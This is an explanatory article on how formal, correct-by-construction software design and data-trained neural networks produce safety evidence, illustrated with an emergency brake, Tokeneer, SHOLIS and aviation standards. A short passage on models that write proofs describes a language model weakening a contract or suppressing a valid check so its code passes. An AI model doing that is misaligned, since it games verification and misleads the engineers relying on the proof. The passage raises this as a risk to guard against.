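# Correct-by-construction design and data-defined neural networks in safety-critical software

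## What separates software built from a specification from software defined by data?

Safety-critical software can kill or injure people, or cause comparable harm, if it fails. It runs aircraft flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems, medical devices and a growing share of the automated functions in cars. For decades, engineers have generally built it by dividing the system into parts, specifying precisely what each part must do, and then showing that each part does it. In the strictest version, correct-by-construction design, a developer turns the specification into code in small steps and shows that each step preserves correctness. Testing then mostly confirms that the process worked and is no longer the main way to find bugs (ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025, *X-by-Construction Meets AI*).

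In machine learning, a developer collects examples of inputs with the right outputs and runs a procedure that adjusts a large formula until it roughly reproduces those outputs. The resulting behaviour is data-defined because it comes from the examples rather than from written rules. Software built from a specification and data-defined software now run in the same cars, and someone has to decide whether each is safe enough.

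### An emergency brake, built two ways

An automatic emergency brake stops or slows a car when it is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. Almost all new light vehicles in the United States have one. The federal rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets track tests in which the car must not touch a pedestrian mannequin, with nobody pressing the brake pedal. The mannequin may cross the road, stand still or walk along it, and in one test a child-sized mannequin steps out from behind parked cars. Test speeds range from 10 to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario. In other tests, the car must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or a gap between two parked vehicles. All the tests are run on dry pavement without rain or fog.

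The US automatic emergency braking rule applies to most manufacturers from September 2029, but in November 2026 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed delaying it to 2031. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

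Suppose a team builds the brake as four modules. The first uses radar and camera signals to detect whether a pedestrian is ahead. The second estimates the distance to that pedestrian and the speed at which the gap is closing. The third divides distance by closing speed to get the time to collision and compares the result with a threshold. For example, a person standing 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) is 2.9 seconds away. The fourth module applies the brakes. Each module has its own inputs and outputs, so an engineer can take it out and examine it alone.

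Another team builds the same brake as a single end-to-end neural network, which takes in raw sensor signals and outputs a brake command. The team trains it on many recordings of traffic, each labeled with the correct response. The network may internally compute something like a distance, but the design doesn't require it to.

Many designs fall between these two. SMIRK, for example, has separate modules for radar tracking, time to collision and braking, but it recognises pedestrians with a trained network. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built this research system, which runs only in a simulator, to work through a complete safety argument in public (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022).

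### Requirement, specification, verification, validation

A requirement specifies what the system must bring about in the world. For SMIRK, the requirement is that the car starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A system that fails the "if" misses pedestrians, and one that fails the "only if" brakes when no such collision is imminent, which is known as ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but noted that the driver can still brake. The driver has almost no defence against ghost braking. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press report on the proposed delay, describes truck drivers' complaints about false braking, including cases set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. Making a given detector more sensitive usually reduces missed pedestrians but increases ghost braking.

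A specification states precisely what a piece of software must do for every permitted input. It concerns signals and numbers, while the requirement concerns people and streets. The software researcher Michael Jackson drew this distinction between the world and the machine, and *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) builds on it. For the module that decides, a specification could say that, given distance *d* in metres and closing speed *v* in metres per second, the software must output "brake" if *v* > 0 and *d*/*v* < 1.5, and "do not brake" otherwise. The condition *v* > 0 is needed because the permitted inputs include a constant gap, for which the software would otherwise divide by zero.

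Verification shows that the implementation meets its specification, while validation shows that the requirement and the specification are right for the real situation. Under the 1.5-second rule, at 50 km/h, the module orders braking when the pedestrian is 20.8 metres away. If the tyres can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 12 metres and the pedestrian is unhurt. On a slippery road that allows only half that deceleration, it needs about 24 metres and hits the pedestrian. Whoever chose 1.5 seconds had a dry road in mind, and verification would not have found this mistake because the module meets its specification on both roads.

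Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate but validation cannot. Validation depends on assumptions about the environment, which they consider often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the job. It also depends on people meaning the same thing by the same words. Shaw retells an old case in which a computer controlling a chemical reactor was supposed to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

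### How training sets the parameters

A neural network is a formula arranged in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum. In many designs, it does so only if the sum is positive. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and once the layout is fixed, they alone determine what the network does. A network that handles camera images commonly has millions of parameters.

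Training usually starts from random parameters. The computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the correct answer. A loss function turns the difference into one number, which is large when the output is badly wrong. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

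$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the parameters together, *L* is the loss and η is the size of the step. The computer repeats this over the examples, often in batches and many times over, until the loss stops improving. The developer then usually freezes the parameters and installs the network.

A toy version has two parameters, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. An output above 0.5 means "brake". The two training examples are a pedestrian, with inputs (2, 1) and target 1, and a shadow, with inputs (1, 3) and target 0. Both parameters start at 0.1, so the output for the pedestrian is 0.3, which is too low to brake. With the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the pedestrian is 2 × (0.3 − 1) × (2, 1), or (−2.8, −1.4). A gradient descent step of size 0.05 raises *w*₁ by 0.14 and *w*₂ by 0.07.

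| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Pedestrian (target 1) | Shadow (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30, no braking | 0.40, no braking |
| After one step on the pedestrian | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.65, brakes | 0.75, brakes |
| After long training on both | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.00, brakes | 0.00, no braking |

One training step on the pedestrian example corrected the missed detection but caused a false one in the shadow, because the outputs for both examples depend on the same two parameters. Further training on both examples finds values that work for both. In a real network, too, every training example can adjust every parameter, though some of the adjustments may be zero for a particular example. Training on a thousand new pictures of cyclists at dusk can therefore change the network's output for a pedestrian at noon, and the developer has no list of which outputs changed.

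### Rules written down and rules inferred

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes the difference as deductive versus inductive construction. The engineer who writes the deciding module works deductively, from the physics of stopping to a threshold and from the threshold to code, and can give a reason for each line. Training works inductively from particular cases, and the resulting rule is whatever the final parameters compute. Developers accept this because they have no alternative for some tasks, such as recognizing pedestrians, whose appearance nobody has managed to define in terms of pixel values.

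Tambon and colleagues conclude that specification used to concern only the code but now has to cover the data and the learning process too. But training examples do not settle what the software should do in cases that fall between them, and networks trained on the same data can behave differently. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) call the knowledge in training data an implicit specification. They trained several networks of different sizes on the same data to suggest manoeuvres on a motorway, then calculated the highest sideways speed each network could suggest towards a lane that another car already occupied. Among the networks for which they found a maximum, it ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, and not every network met the safety limit.

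Software defined by data can still be deterministic. A frozen neural network is a fixed formula, so the same image can give the same output each time, apart from tiny rounding differences if the hardware adds numbers in a varying order. Even when the output is a probability, the network can compute the same probability every time. Ter Beek and colleagues write of the "probabilistic and non-deterministic nature" of AI components. That description fits training, which usually involves random starting values and a random order of examples, and systems that keep changing as new data arrive, but it overstates the contrast between frozen networks and software built from a specification.

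A network's arithmetic is also open to inspection. The developer can print every parameter, and Cheng and colleagues translated whole networks exactly into a set of linear constraints that a solver could search. The solver's results were exact, so Shaw's claim that the statistical basis of machine learning does not permit rigorous reasoning is too strong for the arithmetic of a frozen network. The claim applies much better to generalizing from a finite set of examples to every street the car will drive on. A separate difficulty is that no single parameter has its own specification to check it against.

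Conventional software also contains many numbers that came from data. SMIRK's recogniser, for example, has to work once the time to collision falls below four seconds, a figure the team took from an earlier design and checked against braking distances. Such numbers can cause harm even when the code around them has not changed. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, including systems in hospitals, banks and airlines. Shaw notes that the company had validated the code months earlier and that the new release contained only data. The two approaches differ in how much of the behaviour comes from data and in whether anybody wrote down beforehand what the behaviour should be.

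### Safety evidence and the assurance case

Safety evidence is anything a developer can offer to support a safety claim, such as proofs, analyses, test results, records of how the team worked, and data from operation. It has little value until someone explains what it is evidence for. An assurance case, also called a safety case, provides that explanation in a structured way. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as claims, evidence and argument. The top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on still smaller ones, and each of the lowest claims rests on evidence.

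For the modular brake, the top claim might be that the car brakes for pedestrians when it must, and otherwise leaves the driver alone, within its operational design domain (the roads and weather its makers say it is designed for). The supporting claims are that the detector finds pedestrians often enough, that the deciding module meets its specification, and that the brakes deliver the commanded force. Track tests might support the claim about the detector, and a proof might support the claim about the deciding module. The argument must also show that the smaller claims together are enough to establish the top one. The team with the single network needs the same top claim but must support it with different claims.

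According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the assurance case is the most widely used approach for autonomous systems with learned parts, and within it developers allocate safety requirements to each component. An assurance case can take a lot of work. Borg and colleagues followed a University of York method that calls for 34 separate documents, data sets and other items for one pedestrian recogniser on simulated country roads.

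The requirements for that recogniser look quite different from the specification of the deciding module. The recogniser may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. These targets apply to averages over many images. They do not specify the correct output for any particular image, and they allow some wrong outputs.

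The tolerable number of wrong outputs depends on the harm they can cause. For commercial aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby derive a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) from the rule that no such failure should be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. American roads have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles driven. A limit of one death per billion miles would allow self-driving cars averaging 30 miles per hour about three deaths in a hundred million hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want a far stricter limit. An emergency brake can miss more often than that while the driver it backs up stays attentive. Their rough scale puts weak assurance at a failure rate of 10⁻³, modest at 10⁻⁶ and strong at 10⁻⁹. Converting a miss rate per image into a death rate per hour requires an argument about how often pedestrians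 appear, how misses cluster and what the driver does. The question for both the four modules and the single network is therefore which claims each approach can support, and at what failure rate.

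## How does correct-by-construction design produce safety evidence?

One claim in the safety case for the modular brake is that the deciding module meets its specification. A developer can support this claim with a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. Proofs are hard to write for finished software that was not designed with proof in mind, so correct-by-construction design produces the proof along with the code, one small step at a time.

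The idea goes back to the late 1960s. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed reasoning about programs with statements of the form

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

This means that if the precondition *P* is true before the program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* is true afterwards. At about the same time, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In the 1970s he reversed the order of work, starting from the postcondition and working backwards to what had to be true before each statement, so that he developed the program and its proof together. From the 1990s the British company Praxis turned this into an industrial process, which it called Correctness by Construction.

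### Small steps from specification to code

Hall (2019), in *Principles*, reduces the Praxis process to two rules: do not introduce errors, and remove any error as close as possible to where it was introduced. Most of the method follows from the second rule. The team checks each document before starting the next and keeps the steps between documents small enough to check. It writes the documents in formal notations, in which every sentence has exactly one mathematical meaning, to make this checking possible.

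Tokeneer, which controls the door of a secure room, is the best documented example. A visitor presents a smartcard and a fingerprint, and the software decides whether to unlock the door. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes how Praxis rebuilt the system's core for the US National Security Agency. The team first specified the required behaviour in about 100 pages of English and Z, a notation based on logic and set theory. The specification left some choices open, such as which of several waiting actions the software should handle first. The team settled those choices in a second Z document, the formal design, which also replaced abstract certificates with streams of bits.

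Refinement replaces an abstract description with a more concrete one that still satisfies it. Each refinement carries a proof obligation to show that the concrete version does only what the abstract version allows. *Rigorous System Design* (Sifakis, 2013) describes the benefit as accountability. If an essential property holds at one step and every later step preserves it, the developer can say at any time which requirements the design satisfies and which it may not satisfy.

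In the last step, Praxis wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. Many languages let the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, decide details such as which half of an expression to calculate first. A proof tool would then have to assume an order or try every one. SPARK removes these choices so that each program has one meaning. It also lets the programmer attach a contract to each procedure, with a precondition that callers must satisfy and a postcondition that the procedure must then meet.

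### A braking function and its proof

The emergency brake's 1.5-second rule ignores the fact that stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A better function compares the gap to a stationary obstacle with the distance the car needs, and brakes when

$$g \le v t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Here *g* is the gap, *v* the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the deceleration and *m* a safety margin. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car travels 3 metres before the brakes act and 18.75 metres while braking, or 21.75 metres in all. With a margin of 2 metres, the function must brake when the gap reaches 23.75 metres.

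Small controllers often calculate in whole numbers, so suppose that the speed arrives in centimetres per second and the gap in centimetres. The contract is then:

- Precondition: 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 5,000 and 0 ≤ *g* ≤ 25,000.
- Postcondition: the result is "brake" exactly when *g* ≤ *v*/5 + *v*²/1200 + 200.

The obvious code copies the formula, and it is wrong. Whole-number division drops the remainder, so at a speed of 1,499 the code gets 299 + 1,872 + 200 = 2,371, where the exact value is just over 2,372.3. If the gap is 2,372, the contract requires braking and the code does not brake. A centimetre hardly matters here, but a test at exactly 15 m/s would have missed the fault, because at that speed both divisions come out even. The programmer can avoid division by multiplying everything by 1,200:

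`Brake := 1200 * G <= V * V + 240 * V + 240_000;`

To check this line, the proof tool takes the postcondition and puts the right-hand side of the assignment in place of the result. It then asks whether the precondition guarantees the statement that comes out. King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, describe this as hoisting the postcondition through the procedure body, and it is Dijkstra's backward reasoning done by machine. The product is a verification condition, an ordinary mathematical statement with no program left in it:

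$$1200g \le v^2 + 240v + 240{,}000 \iff g \le \frac{v}{5} + \frac{v^2}{1200} + 200$$

This is true for all *v* and *g*, because dividing the left side by 1,200 gives the right side. A second condition requires every intermediate result to fit in the processor's memory cells. The largest, 30 million, fits easily into 32 bits, which hold numbers up to about 2.1 billion. On a 16-bit processor with a limit of 32,767, the proof would fail and the developer would learn why. For loops, the programmer must also supply an invariant (a condition that stays true on every pass) and a separate argument that the loop ends.

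The proof shows that the function gives the answer the contract specifies for every permitted pair of inputs and never fails on arithmetic. For a function this small, exhaustive testing would work just as well, because a computer could run all of the roughly 125 million pairs. Two more inputs with a thousand values each would raise the number of cases to 125 trillion but add only a few lines to the algebra. The proof does not address whether the requirement's figure of 6 m/s² is the right deceleration for a wet road.

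Testing has little chance of finding some faults in real programs. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* describes one in Java's standard sorting routine that extensive testing had missed for years. The smallest list that triggers it has more than 67 million elements. Once the researchers had written down precisely what the routine was supposed to keep true, they found within an afternoon that it failed to do so.

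### Joining proved parts

The braking function takes its input from one module and sends its output to another. Hoare's rule for running one piece of program after another covers this case:

$$\frac{\{P\}\; C_1\; \{R\} \qquad \{R\}\; C_2\; \{Q\}}{\{P\}\; C_1; C_2\; \{Q\}}$$

If the two statements above the line are true, so is the one below. Applied to contracts, the rule requires that when one part feeds another, the first part's guarantee implies what the second assumes. The contracts together then yield a guarantee for the whole, without anyone having to re-examine the internals of the parts.

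Suppose the distance sensor guarantees a correct gap every 0.05 seconds and the brakes guarantee 6 m/s² after 0.2 seconds. A developer wants to prove that the car, travelling at a steady speed until it brakes, always stops short of the obstacle. In the worst case at 15 m/s, the gap is just above 23.75 metres at one reading, so the function does not brake. The car covers another 0.75 metres before the next reading, brakes at 23 metres and stops with 1.25 metres to spare. At 50 m/s it covers 2.5 metres between readings, which is more than the 2-metre margin, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 km/h. The proof therefore fails unless the developer limits the speed to 40 m/s or enlarges the margin. Testing the modules separately would not have found the problem, because all three meet their contracts.

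Proof tools check that every call in a program meets the called function's precondition. In Tokeneer, the function that returns the administrator's current operation has the precondition that an operation is in progress. AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes a contract that used "and" to join a test for an operation in progress to a call of this function. Ada evaluates both sides of an "and", so the function could be called with no operation in progress. AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, replaced "and" with "and then", which skips the second side when the first is false.

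The largest demonstration of composition in a vehicle came from HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that security testers first took over a commercial quadcopter drone in flight. Over the next 16 months, researchers rewrote much of its software, about 80,000 lines in all, and used contracts between components to prove properties of the whole system. They proved that the drone discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message that reaches the drone eventually reaches the motor controller. The testers then had six weeks with the complete source code and could not break in by radio. The test was short and covered attacks, not crashes, but the same kind of team had succeeded against the original software.

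Composition works less well for time and memory. Proofs about programs usually don't model time, and Sifakis writes that no theory can predict precisely how given software will behave on given hardware. On SHOLIS, a Praxis system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters, the team proved that the non-critical code could not corrupt the critical data, but slow non-critical code could still have delayed a warning. King and colleagues therefore estimated worst-case running times by counting statements and backed up the estimates with tests. They thought they could have proved much less if SHOLIS had been spread over many computers instead of running as one process on one processor.

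### What Praxis measured

Chapman (2005), in *Correctness by Construction*, lists five projects.

| Project | Year | Lines of code | Lines per working day | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS, air traffic system for London | 1992 | 197,000 | about 13 | 0.75 |
| SHOLIS, helicopter limits on ships | 1997 | 27,000 | 7 | 0.22 |
| MULTOS CA, security certificates for smartcards | 1999 | 100,000 | 28 | 0.04 |
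| Naval stores management | 2001 | 39,000 | 11 | 0.05 |
| Tokeneer, access control | 2003 | 10,000 | 38 | 0 |

These are the developer's own figures, and Chapman was one of SPARK's designers. But they use a broad definition of a defect, which includes errors in manuals and design documents as well as code, and they cover the period after delivery. For SHOLIS, the rate is equivalent to about six defects.

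The table is weaker evidence for SPARK than it looks. CDIS had a formal specification but not the strong code checking used in the later projects, and Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* reports that only 30% of MULTOS CA was in SPARK. No second team built the same systems in the ordinary way for comparison. The number of reported defects also depends on how many people use a system and how hard they look.

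SHOLIS is a better comparison because the team recorded how many faults each activity found and how much effort it took. The project took 19 person-years, and the team found 330 faults. The shares below come from *Fault Breakdown*, and the last column is the first divided by the second.

| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
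| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Unit tests | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |

Proving things about the specification took by far the least effort per fault found. Part of the advantage comes from going first, when the easy faults are still there. But an independent group, reading the same specification over the same period to write test cases, found 4 faults in it with similar effort, while the provers found 50. King and colleagues attribute this to the depth of understanding that a proof requires. The people writing the proofs found some faults simply by noticing that the mathematics did not describe what the ship's crew needed.

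The code proofs generated about 9,000 verification conditions, and the tool proved 6,800 of them automatically. The proofs also exposed a path through the program that broke one of the conditions on which the safety proof relied. A developer then put the system into a plainly invalid state by pressing a few buttons on the test installation. Unit testing found faults in two critical calculations that the proofs could not catch, because the SPARK tools of the time could not reason precisely about rounding. The team had not rated the faults by severity, and King and colleagues say that 330 faults from one project are too few to be conclusive.

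### Tokeneer in other people's hands

Tokeneer took 260 person-days. An independent company, SPRE, simulated a year of use in about two weeks of automated tests and logged two failures within the project's scope, both omissions in the user manual. SPRE concluded with 90% confidence that the system's reliability exceeded 0.9999. In 2008 Praxis and the agency released all the project materials, including the code and proofs.

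In October of that year, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis examined two of the source files. In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, Spinellis (2008) criticizes their inconsistent formatting and a list that spells out 17 almost identical file names where a couple of lines would do. Such repetition also inflates the figure of 38 lines a day. A more serious problem, which Spinellis found in less than an hour, was what looked like a logic error. The program keeps a flag that should become true, and stay true, once anything goes wrong with the security log. Everywhere else, the code either set the flag outright or used "or" to combine its old value with the new result. When the code deleted a log file, it used "and", so a successful deletion erased the record of an earlier fault, and a failed deletion went unrecorded if there had been no earlier fault.

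A proof tool can miss such an error even when it works correctly. The line cannot crash the program, and the tools checked the code only against the contracts somebody had written. The team had proved the absence of run-time errors but only some of the security properties.

Barnes (2011) reports in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* that outsiders and newer tools had found five defects in the core. Two were harmless and three were potential security holes. In one of the five, the program multiplied a number from a configuration file by ten before checking that it was in range, so a large enough number could cause an overflow and stop the program, even with the door open. The original proof had left out overflow checks because the tools of the day handled them badly. Barnes, who had worked on the project, argues that stricter tool settings, proof of the remaining security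 properties and a closer look at test coverage would each have caught a different one of the three potential security holes.

Five defects in 9,939 lines is about 0.5 per thousand, which is low for code that outsiders have examined with new tools. Derek Jones was skeptical. In a mailing-list message quoted by Martyn (2017) in *Bursting the formal methods bubble*, he said he had found only praise from "the usual suspects" and that those involved seemed to make a big thing of how few bugs had turned up. The most telling comparison may be with the project's supporting software, which the same engineers wrote by good conventional practice, without formal methods. According to Barnes, later reviewers found the most significant errors there. The supporting code did a different job, so the comparison is imperfect.

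AdaCore later moved Tokeneer to a newer version of SPARK, which at first left 234 checks unproved. Changes to the code and contracts reduced that number to 39, and engineers justified the remaining checks by hand. The company then planted four vulnerabilities in the program, including a back door and an information leak, and its tools detected all four.

### The price of a complete proof

The Praxis teams proved selected properties of selected code. The best-known attempt to prove everything a program does is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the C code always does what the specification requires, which rules out classes of error such as writing past the end of a memory block. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, put the effort at about 20 person-years for some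 8,700 lines of C, including developing the methods and tools. The whole of SHOLIS, with three times as many lines, took 19 person-years. Ganssle calls the cost of proving an operating system "astronomical" in *Getting it Right*, a commentary for engineers of embedded systems.

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler and the hardware, as *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) points out. The SHOLIS team had to switch off its compiler's optimiser after finding a bug in it. CompCert, a C compiler, removes much of this risk because its developers proved that the machine-level program it produces behaves as the C program does. Fisher and colleagues credit such successes to faster computers, better automation and the decision to write code and proof together.

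Automation had also been improving at Praxis. Its naval stores project generated 18,655 verification conditions. *Recent results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (Chapman, 2005) reports that the late 2002 tools left 1,025 of them for people to deal with, and the early 2005 tools left 515.

Adopting correct-by-construction design late still causes problems. Chapman describes a control system whose developers planned to convert the finished code to SPARK after testing. Early progress was fast, but the automatically generated code turned out to break SPARK's rules, the changes came late, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements.

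### Aviation's version: traceability and coverage

Most certified aircraft software has no such proofs. Its developers follow DO-178C, a standard that aviation authorities accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. The standard sorts software into levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels require developers to carry out and record more activities, and to have more of them checked independently.

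Traceability is the counterpart of refinement. The developer links each software requirement to more detailed requirements, those to code, and all of them to tests. The links run in both directions, so a reviewer can spot a requirement that nobody implemented or code that doesn't trace to any requirement. At each link a person judges whether the lower level satisfies the upper one, whereas refinement establishes this with a mathematical proof that a machine can check.

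Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. The developer writes tests from the requirements, runs them and records which parts of the program they reached. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, and level B also requires every decision to evaluate to both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the brake acts if the gap is short, the sensor is healthy and the driver has not overridden it. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. The car brakes in one test, and each of the other three changes a single condition to stop it from braking.

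Gaps in coverage reveal missing tests, missing requirements and dead code, but full coverage does not show that the code is correct. The faulty version of the braking function contains a single comparison, so two tests are enough to satisfy even level A, for example with gaps of 10 and 100 metres at 15 m/s. Both tests pass, but neither detects the rounding error at 14.99 m/s.

MC/DC is also expensive, partly because engineers have to wait for the few realistic copies of the aircraft's hardware. Chapman reports on the mission computer of the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. Lockheed developed it to level A of DO-178B, the preceding edition, with about 80% of the core software in SPARK. The company said it saved 80% of its expected budget for MC/DC testing because the code reached testing with less than a tenth of the usual number of faults. By then it had run only SPARK's simplest analysis,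 which checks, for example, whether the program reads a variable before setting it. The tool located one such error with about an hour's work, after engineers had spent some 30 person-days on a test rig without finding it. Chapman also credits Lockheed's mature processes and formal requirements.

So the two kinds of evidence can support each other, and DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, now lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs.

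### When a trained network writes the code

Large language models can now write a program and its proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave off-the-shelf models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code that a proof tool would accept. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic proof, 44% in Verus, a proof tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write out more of the proof. Models have become much better at machine-checked proof since then, so these rates are best treated as a minimum for current models.

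Such code is written by a trained network whose own behaviour nobody has specified. That does not weaken the proof, because the checker examines only the finished text and accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, whoever wrote it. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten wastes computing time, but an attempt that the checker accepts is as good as an expert's. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* makes the same point about mathematics, where trust rests on the checker, which gives the same result every time, and not on the model. In the brake, a network could write the deciding module and the developer could still prove that module correct. If a network replaced the module, the developer would have to prove the network itself correct.

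The checker shows only that the code meets its formal specification. A model that is allowed to edit the contract can make the proof easier by weakening the postcondition, even to one that any program satisfies. Proof tools also provide legitimate ways to suppress a check, like the 39 hand-written justifications in Tokeneer, and a model could use them to suppress a correct warning. The developer therefore has to lock the specification before the model starts, and a person or a simple script has to look for every assumption the model has added.

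How much effort a model that writes proofs would save depends on how a project's effort was divided. In seL4 most of it went into proof, so such a model removes the main objection to verified software. On SHOLIS, proof took 7% of the effort and unit testing took 25%, so the larger saving would come from dropping tests that the proofs made unnecessary, if the regulator agreed. The Tokeneer team spent 75 of its 260 days writing and proving the core code, and another 57 working out the requirements and specification. A model can draft a specification too, but someone who knows what the system is for still has to read it and decide whether it is right.

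## What does a proof against a specification leave unproved?

The proof of the braking function covers every permitted speed and gap, but it relies on a deceleration of 6 m/s² supplied by whoever wrote the specification. On a wet road the tyres may manage only 3 m/s². At 15 m/s the car then travels 3 metres before the brakes act and another 37.5 metres before it stops, or 40.5 metres in all. The proof remains valid because the function orders braking 23.75 metres from the obstacle, as its contract requires, but the car hits the obstacle at about 36 km/h.

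The conclusion that the car stops in time needs two premises:

$$\text{the code meets its specification} \;\land\; \text{the world behaves as assumed} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the car stops in time}$$

A proof tool can establish the first premise, and a developer can prove that the two premises together imply the conclusion. The second premise is about tyres and asphalt, so no proof can establish it.

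If the specification assumed 3 m/s² instead, the car would still hit the obstacle on ice. At 15 m/s the function would also start braking 42.5 metres from the obstacle, almost 19 metres earlier than a dry road requires, and drivers would experience more ghost braking. Even on a dry road the available deceleration varies, because a tyre divides a limited amount of grip between braking and cornering. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, cite this friction limit as an example of how strongly the boundary of safe behaviour depends on context. In the simplest model, a bend that takes up 80% of the grip leaves 60% for braking, which reduces the 6 m/s² to 3.6 and increases the stopping distance to about 34 metres. The car could estimate the friction as it drives, but the accuracy of that estimate would be another assumption about the world.

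### Jackson's argument and the replies

In July 2020 Michael Jackson asked a mailing list of safety engineers what "correctness" means in the phrase Correctness by Construction. Dewi Daniels answered that it means compliance with requirements. Another member's answer was 90% fewer defects in delivered systems. Jackson replied that all the definitions concerned the execution of code, whereas a cyber-physical system, in which software monitors and controls physical things, consists of the software and the "problem world" outside the computer. For a car's brake, the problem world includes the car, the road, the pedestrian and the driver. Correct-by-construction design that covers only the software can therefore remove only some of the system's defects. Jackson also objected to a "logical firewall" between the two parts, arguing that developers produce the behaviour of both together.

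Most of those who replied accepted this but disagreed about what to do. Olwen Morgan wrote that the method catches errors in the production of code, "And that's all it does", so users still have to test whether they got the right thing. Martyn Thomas, a founder of Praxis, knew of no way to guarantee that requirements fit the real problem, and doubted that one was possible even in theory. But he pointed out that formalizing an informal specification can raise hundreds of questions for the customer, even on a medium-sized system. The SHOLIS proofs also exposed mismatches with what the users needed. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes a similar argument about security. Writing a specification forces a team to state early which parts of a system trust which others, but a proof can succeed even if that trust is misplaced.

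David Crocker, whose company sells a verification tool, proposed including a model of the physical system in the specification, so that proofs would cover both the software and the world. Crocker added that the hard part is making the model accurate and complete enough for the proofs to be meaningful. Jackson answered that developers need such a model, because without it they are programming a machine, the physical world, whose instructions have no adequate definition. Designers build a processor to behave as its manual describes, but roads and pedestrians are not built to match a description. Jackson therefore hoped for a discipline of modelling rather than a theory that would guarantee that the model fits the world.

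Peter Ladkin defended the narrow meaning of the term on practical grounds. Safety standards treat requirements and software as separate processes, often in separate organisations, and he thought the standards handle the interface between the two rather poorly. Software developers generally receive a finished requirements specification and have little opportunity to send comments back, so a programmer who notices the figure of 6 m/s² may have no one to report it to.

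The share of failures that start beyond that interface is uncertain. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, sees good reason to think that most software failures have causes other than a program violating its formal specification. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by egdaylight, goes further and attributes "virtually all" accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. Both are judgements from long experience, not counts. They may also partly reflect how thoroughly developers of critical systems already check code against its requirements, which would leave other errors to cause most accidents.

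### Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two identical units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a value called the horizontal bias into an integer, and on Ariane 5's path the value was too large to convert. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed physical limits or a large margin made them safe and because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%.

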